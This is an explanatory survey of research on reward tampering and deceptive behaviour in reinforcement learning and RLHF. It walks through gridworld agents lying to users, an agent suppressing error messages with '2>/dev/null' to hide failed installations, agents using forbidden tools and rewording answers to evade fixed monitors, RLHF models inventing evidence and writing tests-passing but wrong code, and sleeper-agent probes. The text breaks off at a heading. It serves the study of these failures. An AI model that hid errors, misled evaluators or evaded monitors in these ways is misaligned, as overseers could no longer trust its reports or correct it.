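Everitt and colleagues discuss two ways of making learning uninfluenceable. In one, direct learning, the agent's objective is the intended reward itself, which it never observes, and the user's corrections are only evidence about that reward. Changing d or r wouldn't help the agent, since its objective doesn't depend on them. In the gridworld, if the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to her as soon as it can and then gathers diamonds. It would ignore an unreliable source of corrections if the grid also contained one.

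Its diagram still has a path from the agent's action through the user's answer to the reward, but this path passes through the agent's later decisions, so the answer can help the agent only by giving it information. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent has no instrumental goal for the user's answers except to make them more informative, again assuming that the answers are private, reveal nothing about how the world will change and don't directly affect the reward.

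This design applies the evidential view of ratings and has the same weak point, because someone has to tell the agent how users answer in each situation. Suppose the agent begins with no idea whether the user wants rocks or diamonds. In its model, she answers correctly nine times out of ten, whatever it has told her. She actually wants diamonds, but the agent tells her that the rocks are uncut diamonds, so she asks for the rocks. The agent is now 90 per cent confident that it should gather rocks, and values that plan at 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. If it had been honest, she would have asked for diamonds, and its best plan would have been worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8.

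If the agent consistently relied on this model, it wouldn't plan the lie, because it would expect her answer to be the same either way. But it would still draw the wrong conclusion if it misled her by accident. The danger is greater if the agent learns from experience how she reacts while its rule for interpreting her answers stays fixed. It can then discover that the lie doubles the value of its plan. With a correct model of misled users, the lie would be useless, because her answer would leave the agent at 50 per cent, where both plans are worth zero.

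Such a model is hard to get. One common proposal assumes that the user is roughly rational, and so more likely to do things that serve her goals better. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption doesn't hold for answers the agent has corrupted, which need not be rational. A poor model can also make the agent ignore a correction that was right.

Even with a perfect model, the agent has a strong incentive to gather information, and some ways of doing so are harmful. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about her preferences. Uninfluenceable learning prevents the agent from choosing the answer, but doesn't limit what it may do to get the answer sooner.

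### The reward that would have been

The second approach, counterfactual reward, doesn't require specifying how misled people answer. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to maximise a reward somebody will write on a paper in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write that reward itself. Under the counterfactual approach, it has to maximise the reward that person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. Writing its own note then doesn't help, because the note is not evidence of what the person would have written.

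Designers can choose a fixed safe policy and have the agent optimise the reward function that would have resulted from following it. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that she would have set the parameters to favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds whatever the parameters' actual values are.

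Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in the career grid, where the safe policy was to go straight to the mother. When each parent was equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. By its own measure, its reward averaged 5.2, but it was only 2.45 when scored by the mother's answer. The counterfactual agent walked further to ask the mother and earned 5.0.

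These scores favour the counterfactual agent by construction, since the mother's answer counted as correct only because the safe policy would have asked her. If the safe policy had been to ask the father, his answer would have counted as correct instead. The experiment shows that the agent will stick to a standard its designers have chosen even when an easier one is available, but it can't show whether the chosen standard is a good one.

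Choosing a safe policy is harder for an assistant that talks to people. If the safe policy were silence, the traveller with one suitcase would not have learned about the baggage fee, and the assistant would be working for her uninformed preferences. If the policy were to tell her the important facts, designers would need to know which facts those are. The method also assumes that the agent can learn how people form their judgements, and that people would form them the same way in the imagined world as in the real one.

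A counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction. Suppose the user sees it crush a plant while pushing a diamond and tells it to stop. She would not have said this if the agent had stood beside her all day, so the instruction may not count.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to prevent rigging have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores the possibility that someone might change the learning process itself. It would then have no reason to resist if the user found a fault and replaced that process.

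### One lie, classified in two ways

The lie about uncut diamonds can count as two kinds of tampering. If the user believes it and sets r to +1, the agent has influenced the feedback that determines its reward function, which is feedback tampering. The lie changes her answer, which changes the parameters, which in turn change the reward.

Suppose instead that there are no parameters. The user looks at the goal area every evening and awards a point for each diamond she thinks is there. She still wants only diamonds, but the lie has changed which objects she believes are diamonds. If we treat her judgement as the reward function, the agent has tampered with the input to that function. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing the relation between the relevant facts and what the reward function receives, beyond the range its designers intended.

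The gridworld for input tampering resembles the robot hand example. The agent sees only four squares, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain square, like taping a picture to a camera lens. It gets the highest observed reward by covering all four squares with fakes and going to the goal area.

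In both versions of the lie, the agent says the same words and the user forms the same false belief, but her answer is used differently. In RLHF, a rater's answers usually train a reward model, so lying to the rater is feedback tampering. If the rating itself is the reward, the same lie is input tampering. The corrupt feedback MDP of Kumar and colleagues can represent both with one corruption function.

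The distinction affects which remedies work. The version of current-reward optimisation that ignores time inconsistency removes the agent's reason to lie in order to change r, but not its reason to mislead the user at the evening inspections. The agent plans by the user's present standard, and can predict that by this standard she will award two points for rocks she believes to be diamonds.

To address input tampering, Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. An agent that tapes pictures to its lens may still represent the goal area as empty, in which case it would get no reward. Similarly, an agent that lied about the rocks would get no reward for them if it still represented them as rocks. But if the reward function misinterprets those beliefs, the agent may be able to exploit the error. Ward, Everitt and colleagues add in *Reward Hacking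 from a Causal Perspective* (2023) that if people reward an agent partly for what they find inside its network, the agent may gain by making its internal workings harder to interpret.

They also explain that the problem is general because a person normally has to see what the agent has done before judging it, so its behaviour can affect its reward by changing her beliefs. This is true even when the agent gives only a single answer. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes decoupled approval, which collects approval for actions chosen separately from the ones the agent takes.

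### When the user's wishes are within reach

Everitt and colleagues assume that the intended reward stays fixed. If the agent can change what the user wants, as Alice's assistant did, the diagram needs another arrow from the agent's action to the intended reward, and the remedies work less well.

Direct learning is the most vulnerable because its objective is to satisfy whatever the user truly wants, so it gains by persuading her to want something easier to provide. If she comes to prefer rocks, it can earn 2 instead of 1. Its model of how people answer won't detect this, because she now asks for rocks sincerely. A current-reward agent that takes time inconsistency into account has the opposite incentive, to prevent her from changing her mind, since she might then correct its parameters. The version that ignores time inconsistency has neither incentive. Counterfactual reward also removes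 both in principle, but the agent would have to predict how her wishes would have developed without its influence, which is much harder than predicting how she would set two parameters.

Ward and colleagues discuss two further designs. The first penalises an agent for making the user's preferences differ from what they would have been if it had done nothing or taken some other safe action. This discourages persuasion, but also gives the agent a reason to stop the user from developing new interests. The second, a path-specific objective, calculates the agent's reward as if its action had no effect on the user's preferences. The agent then has no reason to change or preserve them, although they may still drift as a side effect, as when a recommender traps people in an echo chamber.

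Designers who use a path-specific objective have to decide which of an action's effects to leave out of the calculation. An assistant that books flights should tell the user about the baggage fee and get credit for it. If the designers leave out every effect on her beliefs, it gets no credit. If they leave out only the effects on her preferences, it can still gain by lying about the price.

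## An agent that hides its errors from the log its evaluator reads

An agent can mislead its evaluator without stating anything false, by keeping something out of the record. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an agent that installs software by typing commands on a user's computer. The evaluator sees only a log of the output. A failed installation normally puts an error message in the log, but the agent can add `2>/dev/null` to a command, which discards error messages before they reach it.

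Unlike Alice, this evaluator wants the same thing throughout. Her only handicap is a limited view, like that of the people who watched the robot hand, and she would score the agent correctly if she could see everything it did. The intended reward is therefore easier to define than it was for the personal assistant. It is the score she would give if she had seen the whole run.

### The payoff from hiding a failure

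The agent first installs graphics drivers, which always works and earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and a visible failure subtracts 5. A hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r measures the evaluator's extra dislike of concealment.

| What happens | What the log contains | True total |
|---|---|---|
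| The agent stops after the drivers | drivers installed | 1 |
| CUDA installs, with or without error suppression | drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA fails openly | drivers installed, then an error | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent suppresses the error | drivers installed | −4 − r |

The first and last rows leave identical logs. Let h be the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when she reads such a log. Her estimate of the total is then

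(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

An open failure gets −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than admitting it whenever 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

h < 5 / (5 + r).

If r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83 per cent. So the evaluator can think a hidden failure is much more likely than not and still reward the agent for hiding one. If the evaluator dislikes concealment more, the threshold is lower (50 per cent if r is 5), but this has no effect if the evaluator suspects nothing.

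Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time, that r is 1 and that h is 0.5. The agent's three sensible plans have these average totals:

| Plan after installing the drivers | True average | Average in the evaluator's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and suppress any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the last plan because it looks a full point better than open logging to the evaluator, though it is actually half a point worse. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated evaluator's choices with many values of r and h, and the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the values the formula predicts. The simulated evaluator followed all the model's assumptions, however, so this result confirms the mathematics but is not evidence about people.

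An evaluator with h at 0.5 is badly wrong about this agent. It always attempts CUDA, so a log that mentions only the drivers always means a hidden failure. If she knew that, h would be 1 and hiding the failure would no longer benefit the agent. Lang and colleagues show that if an evaluator knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, her average estimate would equal the true average, even if she saw nothing. They call this case unrealistic. In practice the agent's policy changes during training, and it benefits from hiding errors as long as her beliefs lag behind those changes.

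More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA has only a 10 per cent chance of installing, so the agent ought to stop after the drivers. With r at 1 and h at 0.9, stopping is worth 1 but looks like −4.4, because the evaluator takes the short log for a cover-up. Trying CUDA openly is worth −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly, so RLHF selects it. The agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, to avoid appearing to have hidden a failure. If the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no value of h leads RLHF to select stopping, because an agent that stops always leaves the suspicious log, while one that suppresses errors leaves it only when the installation fails.

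### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To generalise from the example, Lang and colleagues write G(s) for the true return of a run s, meaning the total reward for everything that happened in it. The evaluator sees only an observation O(s), such as a log, and has a belief B about which runs could have produced it. The return she believes in is the average over those possibilities:

G_obs(s) = sum over possible runs s' of B(s' | O(s)) × G(s').

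A policy's true value, J, is the average of G over the runs it produces, and its apparent value, J_obs, is the average of G_obs over those runs. Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if she had seen everything, so the reward model learns G_obs and training maximises J_obs.

The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs, or zero. Each policy has an average of both, and Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

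- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and its apparent value are both higher than the reference policy's.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the reference policy's.

Overjustification means sacrificing too much to inform the evaluator. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If the report fills the hour, the adviser is better informed, but the two have no time left to plan.

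Their main theorem compares a policy with the highest true value to a policy with the highest apparent value, where neither is best on both measures. Relative to the truly best policy, the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It also assumes that the evaluator compares runs by G_obs, with random errors that follow the preference formula of Christiano and colleagues, and that RLHF has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest J_obs.

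The proof rests on one identity. For any policy,

J_obs − J = average overestimation error − average underestimation error.

Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises J_obs and lowers J, so the gap between them grows. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. A rise in overestimation together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation together with the lower J is overjustification. In the CUDA example with even odds, the gap grows from 0 to 1.5 points, entirely from overestimation.

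The theorem does little more than classify failures. It doesn't predict that RLHF will fail or how bad a failure will be. RLHF selects the right policy if CUDA has a good chance of installing and the evaluator's suspicion is above the threshold. An inaccurate estimate isn't a reliable sign of a bad policy, since Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the evaluator overestimates an optimal policy. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on people's choices without a separate reward model. That method has the same two failures.

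The theorem rests on the assumption that what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the world, so the agent can't simply tell her how things went. This excludes much of what chatbots do. Lang and colleagues mention an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing, but they leave such cases out of the analysis.

### An agent that logs too much

In a companion example, the agent has installed the programming language Python and should now try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so it looks the same whether the agent installs NumPy successfully or never tries. The agent can also ask for verbose output, which proves that the installation worked but fills the log with text the evaluator would rather not read.

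Counting from the point where Python is in place, a quiet success is worth 5, a failure costs 1 and a verbose success is worth 5 − r. Let t be the probability that the evaluator gives to a quiet success when the log is silent, so that silence looks worth 5t to her. If NumPy installs half the time and r is 1, the averages are:

| Plan after installing Python | True average | Looks like, to a sceptic (t = 0.1) | Looks like, to a trusting evaluator (t = 0.9) |
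|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install with verbose output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

With a sceptical evaluator, the agent gives up half a point of real value to prove that it did the work. This is overjustification without deceptive inflation, since she believes nothing false about the result. With a trusting evaluator, the agent skips installing NumPy and still receives credit for it. The agent switches between these behaviours at t = 0.3. Lang and colleagues' trained agents mostly followed this prediction, but in four settings the agent kept using verbose output when it should have switched to skipping.

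Quiet installation is the best plan, but neither evaluator gets it, and given the payoffs, no evaluator in this example would. Skipping NumPy looks the same in the log as a successful quiet installation and carries no risk of a visible error, so evaluators rate it higher than quiet installation at every value of t. Recruiting better-calibrated evaluators would not solve the problem. The developer would have to change either the log or how the training algorithm interprets the evaluator's choices.

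### What the evaluator's choices can reveal

Lang and colleagues consider a designer who knows what the evaluator saw and what she would have believed on seeing it. The designer can then fit a reward function that explains her choices when averaged over her beliefs, instead of assuming she saw everything. This is the evidential view of ratings with a correct model of the evaluator, but even unlimited feedback may not determine the intended reward.

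The CUDA example is one of the bad cases because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks both equally likely when she sees that log. We can infer from her choices that a successful installation is worth 10 points on average, but not how much it is worth in each case. It is actually worth 10 in both. A reward of 20 for success with suppression and 0 for success without it would lead to the same choices, and an agent trained on that reward would suppress errors.

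The general result describes the changes to the return function that no feedback can detect. Such a change must average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every log she might see. It must also be a change that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the ambiguity and write it as

ker B ∩ im Γ,

where ker B contains the changes that average to zero and im Γ contains the returns that rewards on states can produce. Feedback determines the return function, up to a constant, exactly when zero is the only member of this set. The constant is harmless because it raises the value of every policy equally.

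The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy example because the designer can work out what Python alone is worth from other logs, for instance by comparing visible failures with and without Python. Suppose the evaluator gives a quiet success a probability of 10 per cent and rates a silent log half a point above Python alone. A quiet success must then be worth 5 points more than Python alone, because 10 per cent of 5 is 0.5. But if she were certain that silence meant no attempt, the designer couldn't infer from her choices what a quiet success is worth to her.

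The ambiguity also disappears if the evaluator sees everything, and in some cases if she sees a noisy version of the truth, as long as she reasons correctly and rules nothing out in advance. So random noise can do less harm than a log that always omits the same thing.

Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method in four settings of the two examples, again with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF selected a wrong policy in all four, while the corrected method found the best policy in three. In the fourth, with CUDA at even odds, the agent still hid errors, which the ambiguity in the reward allowed. The reward was also ambiguous in one of the three successful settings, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

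When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about her reward. But describing those beliefs is hard, as it was for the gridworld agent that learned from a user's corrections. For each log, a designer would need the probability the evaluator assigns to every history that could have produced it, and Lang and colleagues concede that nobody forms beliefs about complete histories. They suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features they care about. They also warn that when ambiguity remains, some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

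### Training a monitor to read the full record

A designer can avoid modelling the evaluator's beliefs by having another system read what she doesn't. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, set this up as a game. The agent does a task and earns a reward based on the part of the record that the evaluator sees. A monitor, which is a second language model, reads the whole record and either makes a specific accusation of deception or reports none. A verifier, which stays fixed during training, gives the monitor's report a score V. The monitor earns V, and the agent earns

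observed reward − λV,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. A perfect verifier would award c for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct report of no deception and −c for anything else.

Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier, every equilibrium of the game has an accurate monitor and an honest agent. In an equilibrium, the monitor's report is the best available on every possible record, and the agent can't gain by changing its policy. The proof requires that some honest policy is truly optimal and that the penalty for deception exceeds the gain from it. With a suitably adjusted penalty, the result also holds for an imperfect verifier whose error stays below c/2, where c is the smallest margin by which a correct report beats an incorrect one. Errors that small can't reverse the order of the two reports.

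The monitor must quote the suspicious behaviour and the evidence word for word. A program checks that the quotations are real, and the verifier then judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. When Li and colleagues left out the quotation check, the verifier approved about half of the false accusations, and the agent went back to using a forbidden tool in nearly every episode.

They tested the method on small language models in three environments. In a question-answering task, the agent could search the web or use a lookup tool that returned the correct answer but was, according to its documentation, for internal staff only. A simulated shop offered two forbidden tools of a similar kind. In a role-play, the agent had a private work log that described something it had done wrong, such as leaving a backdoor in a client's code, and the client asked what had happened. The results for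 Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the largest agent in the tests, were:

| Training | Role-play: deceptive answers | Questions: correct without the forbidden tool | Shop: success without forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With a fixed monitor | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| With a monitor trained alongside | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |

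Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of fixed monitors to the agent searching for wordings that they miss. Once a deceptive answer gets through, training reinforces it and it soon becomes common. A monitor that keeps learning can learn to detect new wordings. It needn't be as capable as the agent, since a 3-billion-parameter monitor did about as well with Qwen3-8B as the larger monitor.

Some of Li and colleagues' claims are stronger than their results support. They report an average gain of 39.8 percentage points over the best alternative in the shop, but almost all of it comes from the two smaller agents. For Qwen3-8B, the gain over a fixed monitor is 5.4 points, with margins of seven to eight points on each figure. They also write that training on task reward pushes deception to nearly 100 per cent in every task, but in the role-play it cut Qwen3-8B's deception rate by more than half.

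The theorem gives less protection than the measured error rates suggest. It requires the verifier's error to stay below c/2 on every possible record and report, while Li and colleagues estimate the error from average rates of wrong verdicts. A verifier that is usually right may still reject the same true accusation every time, and an agent is likely to find such exceptions during training. Of the three verifiers they tried, the one based on Google's Gemma-3-4B was barely within the limit even on average, with an estimated error of 0.485c. Li and colleagues prove that training converges under idealised conditions, but say that achieving this in practice remains an open problem.

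The tests also differ from the case of an evaluator who reads the agent's log. No person rated the agent's work during training. In the question-answering task, a program compared the answer with the correct one, and in the role-play, a reward model with access to the private work log scored the answer. Written rules banned the forbidden tools, so the monitor always had a rule to quote. In the terminal example, a monitor would need the command history, which shows the added `2>/dev/null`. The monitor would be of little use if the agent could edit that history too.

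### Whether to call it deception

Lang and colleagues take their idea of deception from Park and others, who define it as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The rise in overestimation error represents the false beliefs, and the rise in apparent value represents the pursuit. Neither quantity is defined in terms of what the agent believes or intends. One argument for this usage is that the evaluator is equally wrong about the installation whatever happened inside the agent. Another is that the false belief isn't an accident, because training selects the hiding policy for the ratings that the belief produces.

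One objection to the formal definition of deceptive inflation is that deceiving someone ordinarily means trying to mislead them. Lang and colleagues acknowledge separate research that includes intention in the definition of deception, such as *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023) by Ward and others. The objection is stronger in the NumPy example, where the agent skips the installation and leaves a completely accurate log, and the evaluator goes wrong because she is too optimistic about a lack of output. The formal definition counts this as deceptive inflation, just as it does suppressing error messages. The word "deceptive" fits the CUDA agent better, since the only effect of `2>/dev/null` there is to keep failures out of the log.

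Li and colleagues stretch the word "deception" further, to cover any use of a forbidden tool. After training on task reward alone, Qwen3-8B used the forbidden lookup in almost every question-answering episode, but it concealed this in only 5.2 per cent of them. In the rest, it broke the rule openly, disclosing the lookup in the statement of sources that accompanied its answer. It still got its reward because the scoring program checked only whether the answer was right.

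Intention matters more for predicting what an agent will do elsewhere. One agent might add `2>/dev/null` out of habit, even on machines where nobody reads the log. Another might keep track of what the evaluator can see, hide errors only when she is watching, and look for another way to hide them if the developers disabled this one. Both would earn the same ratings in the terminal example, and both would meet the definition of deceptive inflation. Developers would need evidence from other situations or from inside the network to tell them apart.

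## Language models whose wrong answers won approval: the 2024 experiment and the 2026 challenge to it

Wen and colleagues used human evaluators in their experiment, unlike the CUDA example, where the evaluator was simulated. They trained language models with RLHF and paid people to judge the models' answers before and after this training. They released their results in 2024 and presented them in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

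Wen and colleagues were looking for what they call U-Sophistry (U for "unintended"), in which a model gets better at convincing evaluators that it is right without getting better at the task, and without its developers intending this. In I-Sophistry, researchers cause the misleading behaviour on purpose, for instance by telling a model to deceive people or by training it to write flawed code. Most earlier work had done that, so sceptics could argue that ordinary training would not produce such behaviour. The experiment mattered because Wen and colleagues said they had used an ordinary training pipeline, a claim that three other researchers disputed in 2026.

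### Two tasks and three training rewards

Both tasks have known right answers, so Wen and colleagues could compare what people approved of with what was correct. The first task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). They reduced each question to two options, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model had to pick an option and argue for it.

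The second task uses APPS, a collection of programming problems. Each problem comes with about 34 unit tests, which run a program on an input and compare its output with the correct one. The model had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. Wen and colleagues first trained each model to imitate good answers. They then trained it further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, using one of three rewards:

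- The task-specific reward for the questions came from a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on answers and arguments. An earlier study of AI debate had collected those verdicts, without a time limit.
- The general reward for the questions came from a reward model fitted to about 38,700 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a prompt to two models and vote for the better reply.
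- The reward for programs was a simple rule. A program earned 1 if it passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

The rule for programs was a substitute for human ratings, which were too few to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs by writing a few easy tests, 2.4 on average. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between full correctness and the evaluators' verdicts.

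Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelance marketplace Upwork to judge answers to the questions. Many were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced an answer. They rated their confidence that an answer was correct on a five-step scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and anything above 50 counted as approval.

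Wen and colleagues screened out careless raters. They hired 45 people for the questions and 20 for the programs, and kept only those who did acceptably in a trial round. For example, they dropped people who simply agreed with the model's arguments.

### More approval, but not more correct answers

Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also made more mistakes, and their false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs they judged right) rose sharply.

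| Set-up | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training on the task-specific reward, evaluators approved 41% of the wrong answers before training and about 65% afterwards. Both false positive rates come from these questions, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the rise. Each set-up had about 100 such questions.

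Approval rose by much less than the false positive rate because the approval rate also includes right answers. If we assume that correctness didn't change, we can use the other figures to estimate how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Let x be the number of wrong answers in every 100 that newly won approval, and y the number of right answers that newly lost it. Approval then rises by x − y and evaluators' errors rise by x + y. For the programs, x − y is 14.3 and x + y is 14.4, so almost all the extra approval went to wrong programs. For the task-specific reward, x is about 11 and y is about 5. Evaluators there had apparently also become worse at recognising right answers, and their error rate of 58.5 per cent was worse than chance.

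Evaluators were also more confident in their mistaken judgments. On the questions, they more often gave 100 per cent confidence to a wrong answer. On the programs, their confidence shifted mainly towards 75 per cent, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

The models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but did so more convincingly afterwards. One question was about what redirecting funds towards open-access journals would do. The starting model supported the wrong option with loose reasoning about publishers' costs, while the trained model supported the same option with what looked like quotations from the text, with named researchers and sums in billions of dollars. An evaluator agreed with the trained model and gave the statistics as a reason.

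Some of the evidence the trained model gave was real but selective. One science-fiction story left readers to work out whether a race called the Belphins were robots or aliens. The model argued for aliens, the wrong answer, and quoted fragments of the story that seemed to support it. Selective quotation is harder to catch than invented quotation, because an evaluator who looks for the words in the passage will find them.

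Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and evaluators noticed. Wen and colleagues also found that after RLHF its arguments kept to one side and the gaps in their logic were subtler.

Wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all the tests the evaluator wrote, usually three to five. In one case, evaluators recognised that the starting model's program was wrong but approved the trained model's program, which passed fewer of the full set of APPS tests (26.8 per cent against 58.3 per cent).

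The code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled branching, so evaluators relied more on tests, on which it did well. It also contained fewer of the mistakes that experienced programmers look for first. In a problem about giving change to a queue of cinema-goers, the starting model's program looked two places back in the queue without checking that anyone was there, and evaluators saw this at once. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no mistake as obvious as that.

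As with the robot hand, the model did not need to learn how evaluators think. Training rewarded it only for passing two easy tests, and people in a hurry also check programs with a few easy tests.

### Checks on the evaluators, and a control

Wen and colleagues found no sign that evaluators put less work into judging the trained models, which would have been a more mundane explanation. On the questions, people used the full three minutes for both versions. On the programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety.

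The rise in error rates was also spread across most evaluators, so a few gullible ones don't explain it. On the questions, error rates rose for 71 per cent of evaluators under the task-specific reward and 76 per cent under the general reward. On the programs, they rose for 90 per cent. The rise was statistically clear for the questions, with p-values of 0.003. For the programs, the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, which is unsurprising with ten evaluators.

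Wen and colleagues also trained models on R*, rewarding an answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every test. They had people judge the results on 160 of the original 250 problems. This time correctness rose. The false positive rate rose far less than under the other rewards, and approval rose slightly or fell. On the questions, the reward did not depend on the argument, so the arguments were unconvincing and people often marked themselves unsure.

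This control is useful because it ties the misleading behaviour to the reward rather than to reinforcement learning itself. It also shows that the training code could teach a model to do the task. But it doesn't establish that the rewards were flawed in the way human ratings normally are, and most of the later dispute is about that.

### A probe that had caught planted deception

If people can't see that an answer is wrong, a developer may be able to find a trace of the error inside the model with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. MacDiarmid and colleagues had used one in 2024 on a "sleeper agent", a model that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Their probe scored 99.3 per cent on AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one,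 compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The method needs only two short exchanges to start, in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked if it is helpful. The difference in internal activity between them gives a direction, and the probe measures how far a new output lies along it. Wen and colleagues tried to give the method a better chance by replacing the direction with a small neural network and searching over many settings. They reported the best score they found, which was near perfect on the sleeper agent but not much better than guessing on the model they had trained with RLHF.

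"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" concludes that a method's success at detecting planted deception is a poor guide to how well it will detect U-Sophistry. One possible reason is that a sleeper agent has two modes, and a probe can detect the switch between them. A model that has learned to write tangled code that passes easy tests may have no separate mode for misleading people, and may not represent its program as wrong at all. A lie detector would then have no hidden knowledge to find. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and it covered only one family of probes.

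### The 2026 challenge

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in reward can cause large changes in behaviour, called the 2024 experiment's main result a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of its thesis. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenged the result in a post on the ICLR 2026 blog track, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argued that major bugs had made the experiment's set-up unrealistic and very easy to exploit.

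They had meant to build on the experiment, not to attack it. While re-running the question task with the original code, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 per cent of the time. The published starting model already answered B in 88.5 per cent of cases, which its makers hadn't known. That led Chandna and colleagues to read the code closely. They allege the following faults:

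| Set-up | What they found in the code | Effect they expect |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | The reward model never saw the story, either while it was learning or during RLHF | It could learn to reward convincing arguments, but not correct ones |
| Questions, general reward | The reward model didn't see the story during RLHF | It had no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one |
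| Questions, both rewards | The model in training saw only the start of each story | It had to guess most answers and invent support for them |
| Programs | Problem descriptions stopped at 384 tokens, which cut off roughly a third of them | It might write complicated code to cover whatever the missing text could have required |
| Programs | The model's own output stopped at 384 tokens | It might write dense code to fit the limit, and dense code is harder to judge |

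The code kept only 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of an average passage. Some cutting was unavoidable because Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, but the code kept less than an eighth of that. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to determine the answer. It classified 88.6 per cent of those in the training set and 86.4 per cent of those in the validation set as insufficient.

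Those figures probably overstate the problem a little. GPT-4o picked the right answer from the full story more than 90 per cent of the time, but its instructions asked whether the shortened text settled the answer unambiguously, so a passage that merely made one option more likely would count as insufficient. The control trained on R* probably used the same shortened stories. If so, a model could still learn to answer somewhat better when rewarded for correctness. The missing text made it much harder to do the task honestly, though perhaps not impossible.

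Chandna and colleagues expect all of these faults to exaggerate the effect. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on their users' own ratings. But they dispute that this experiment shows how often it happens when developers train on the ratings of hired annotators. So neither side treats the evaluators' approval of wrong answers as the reward that developers wanted.

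### The corrected run
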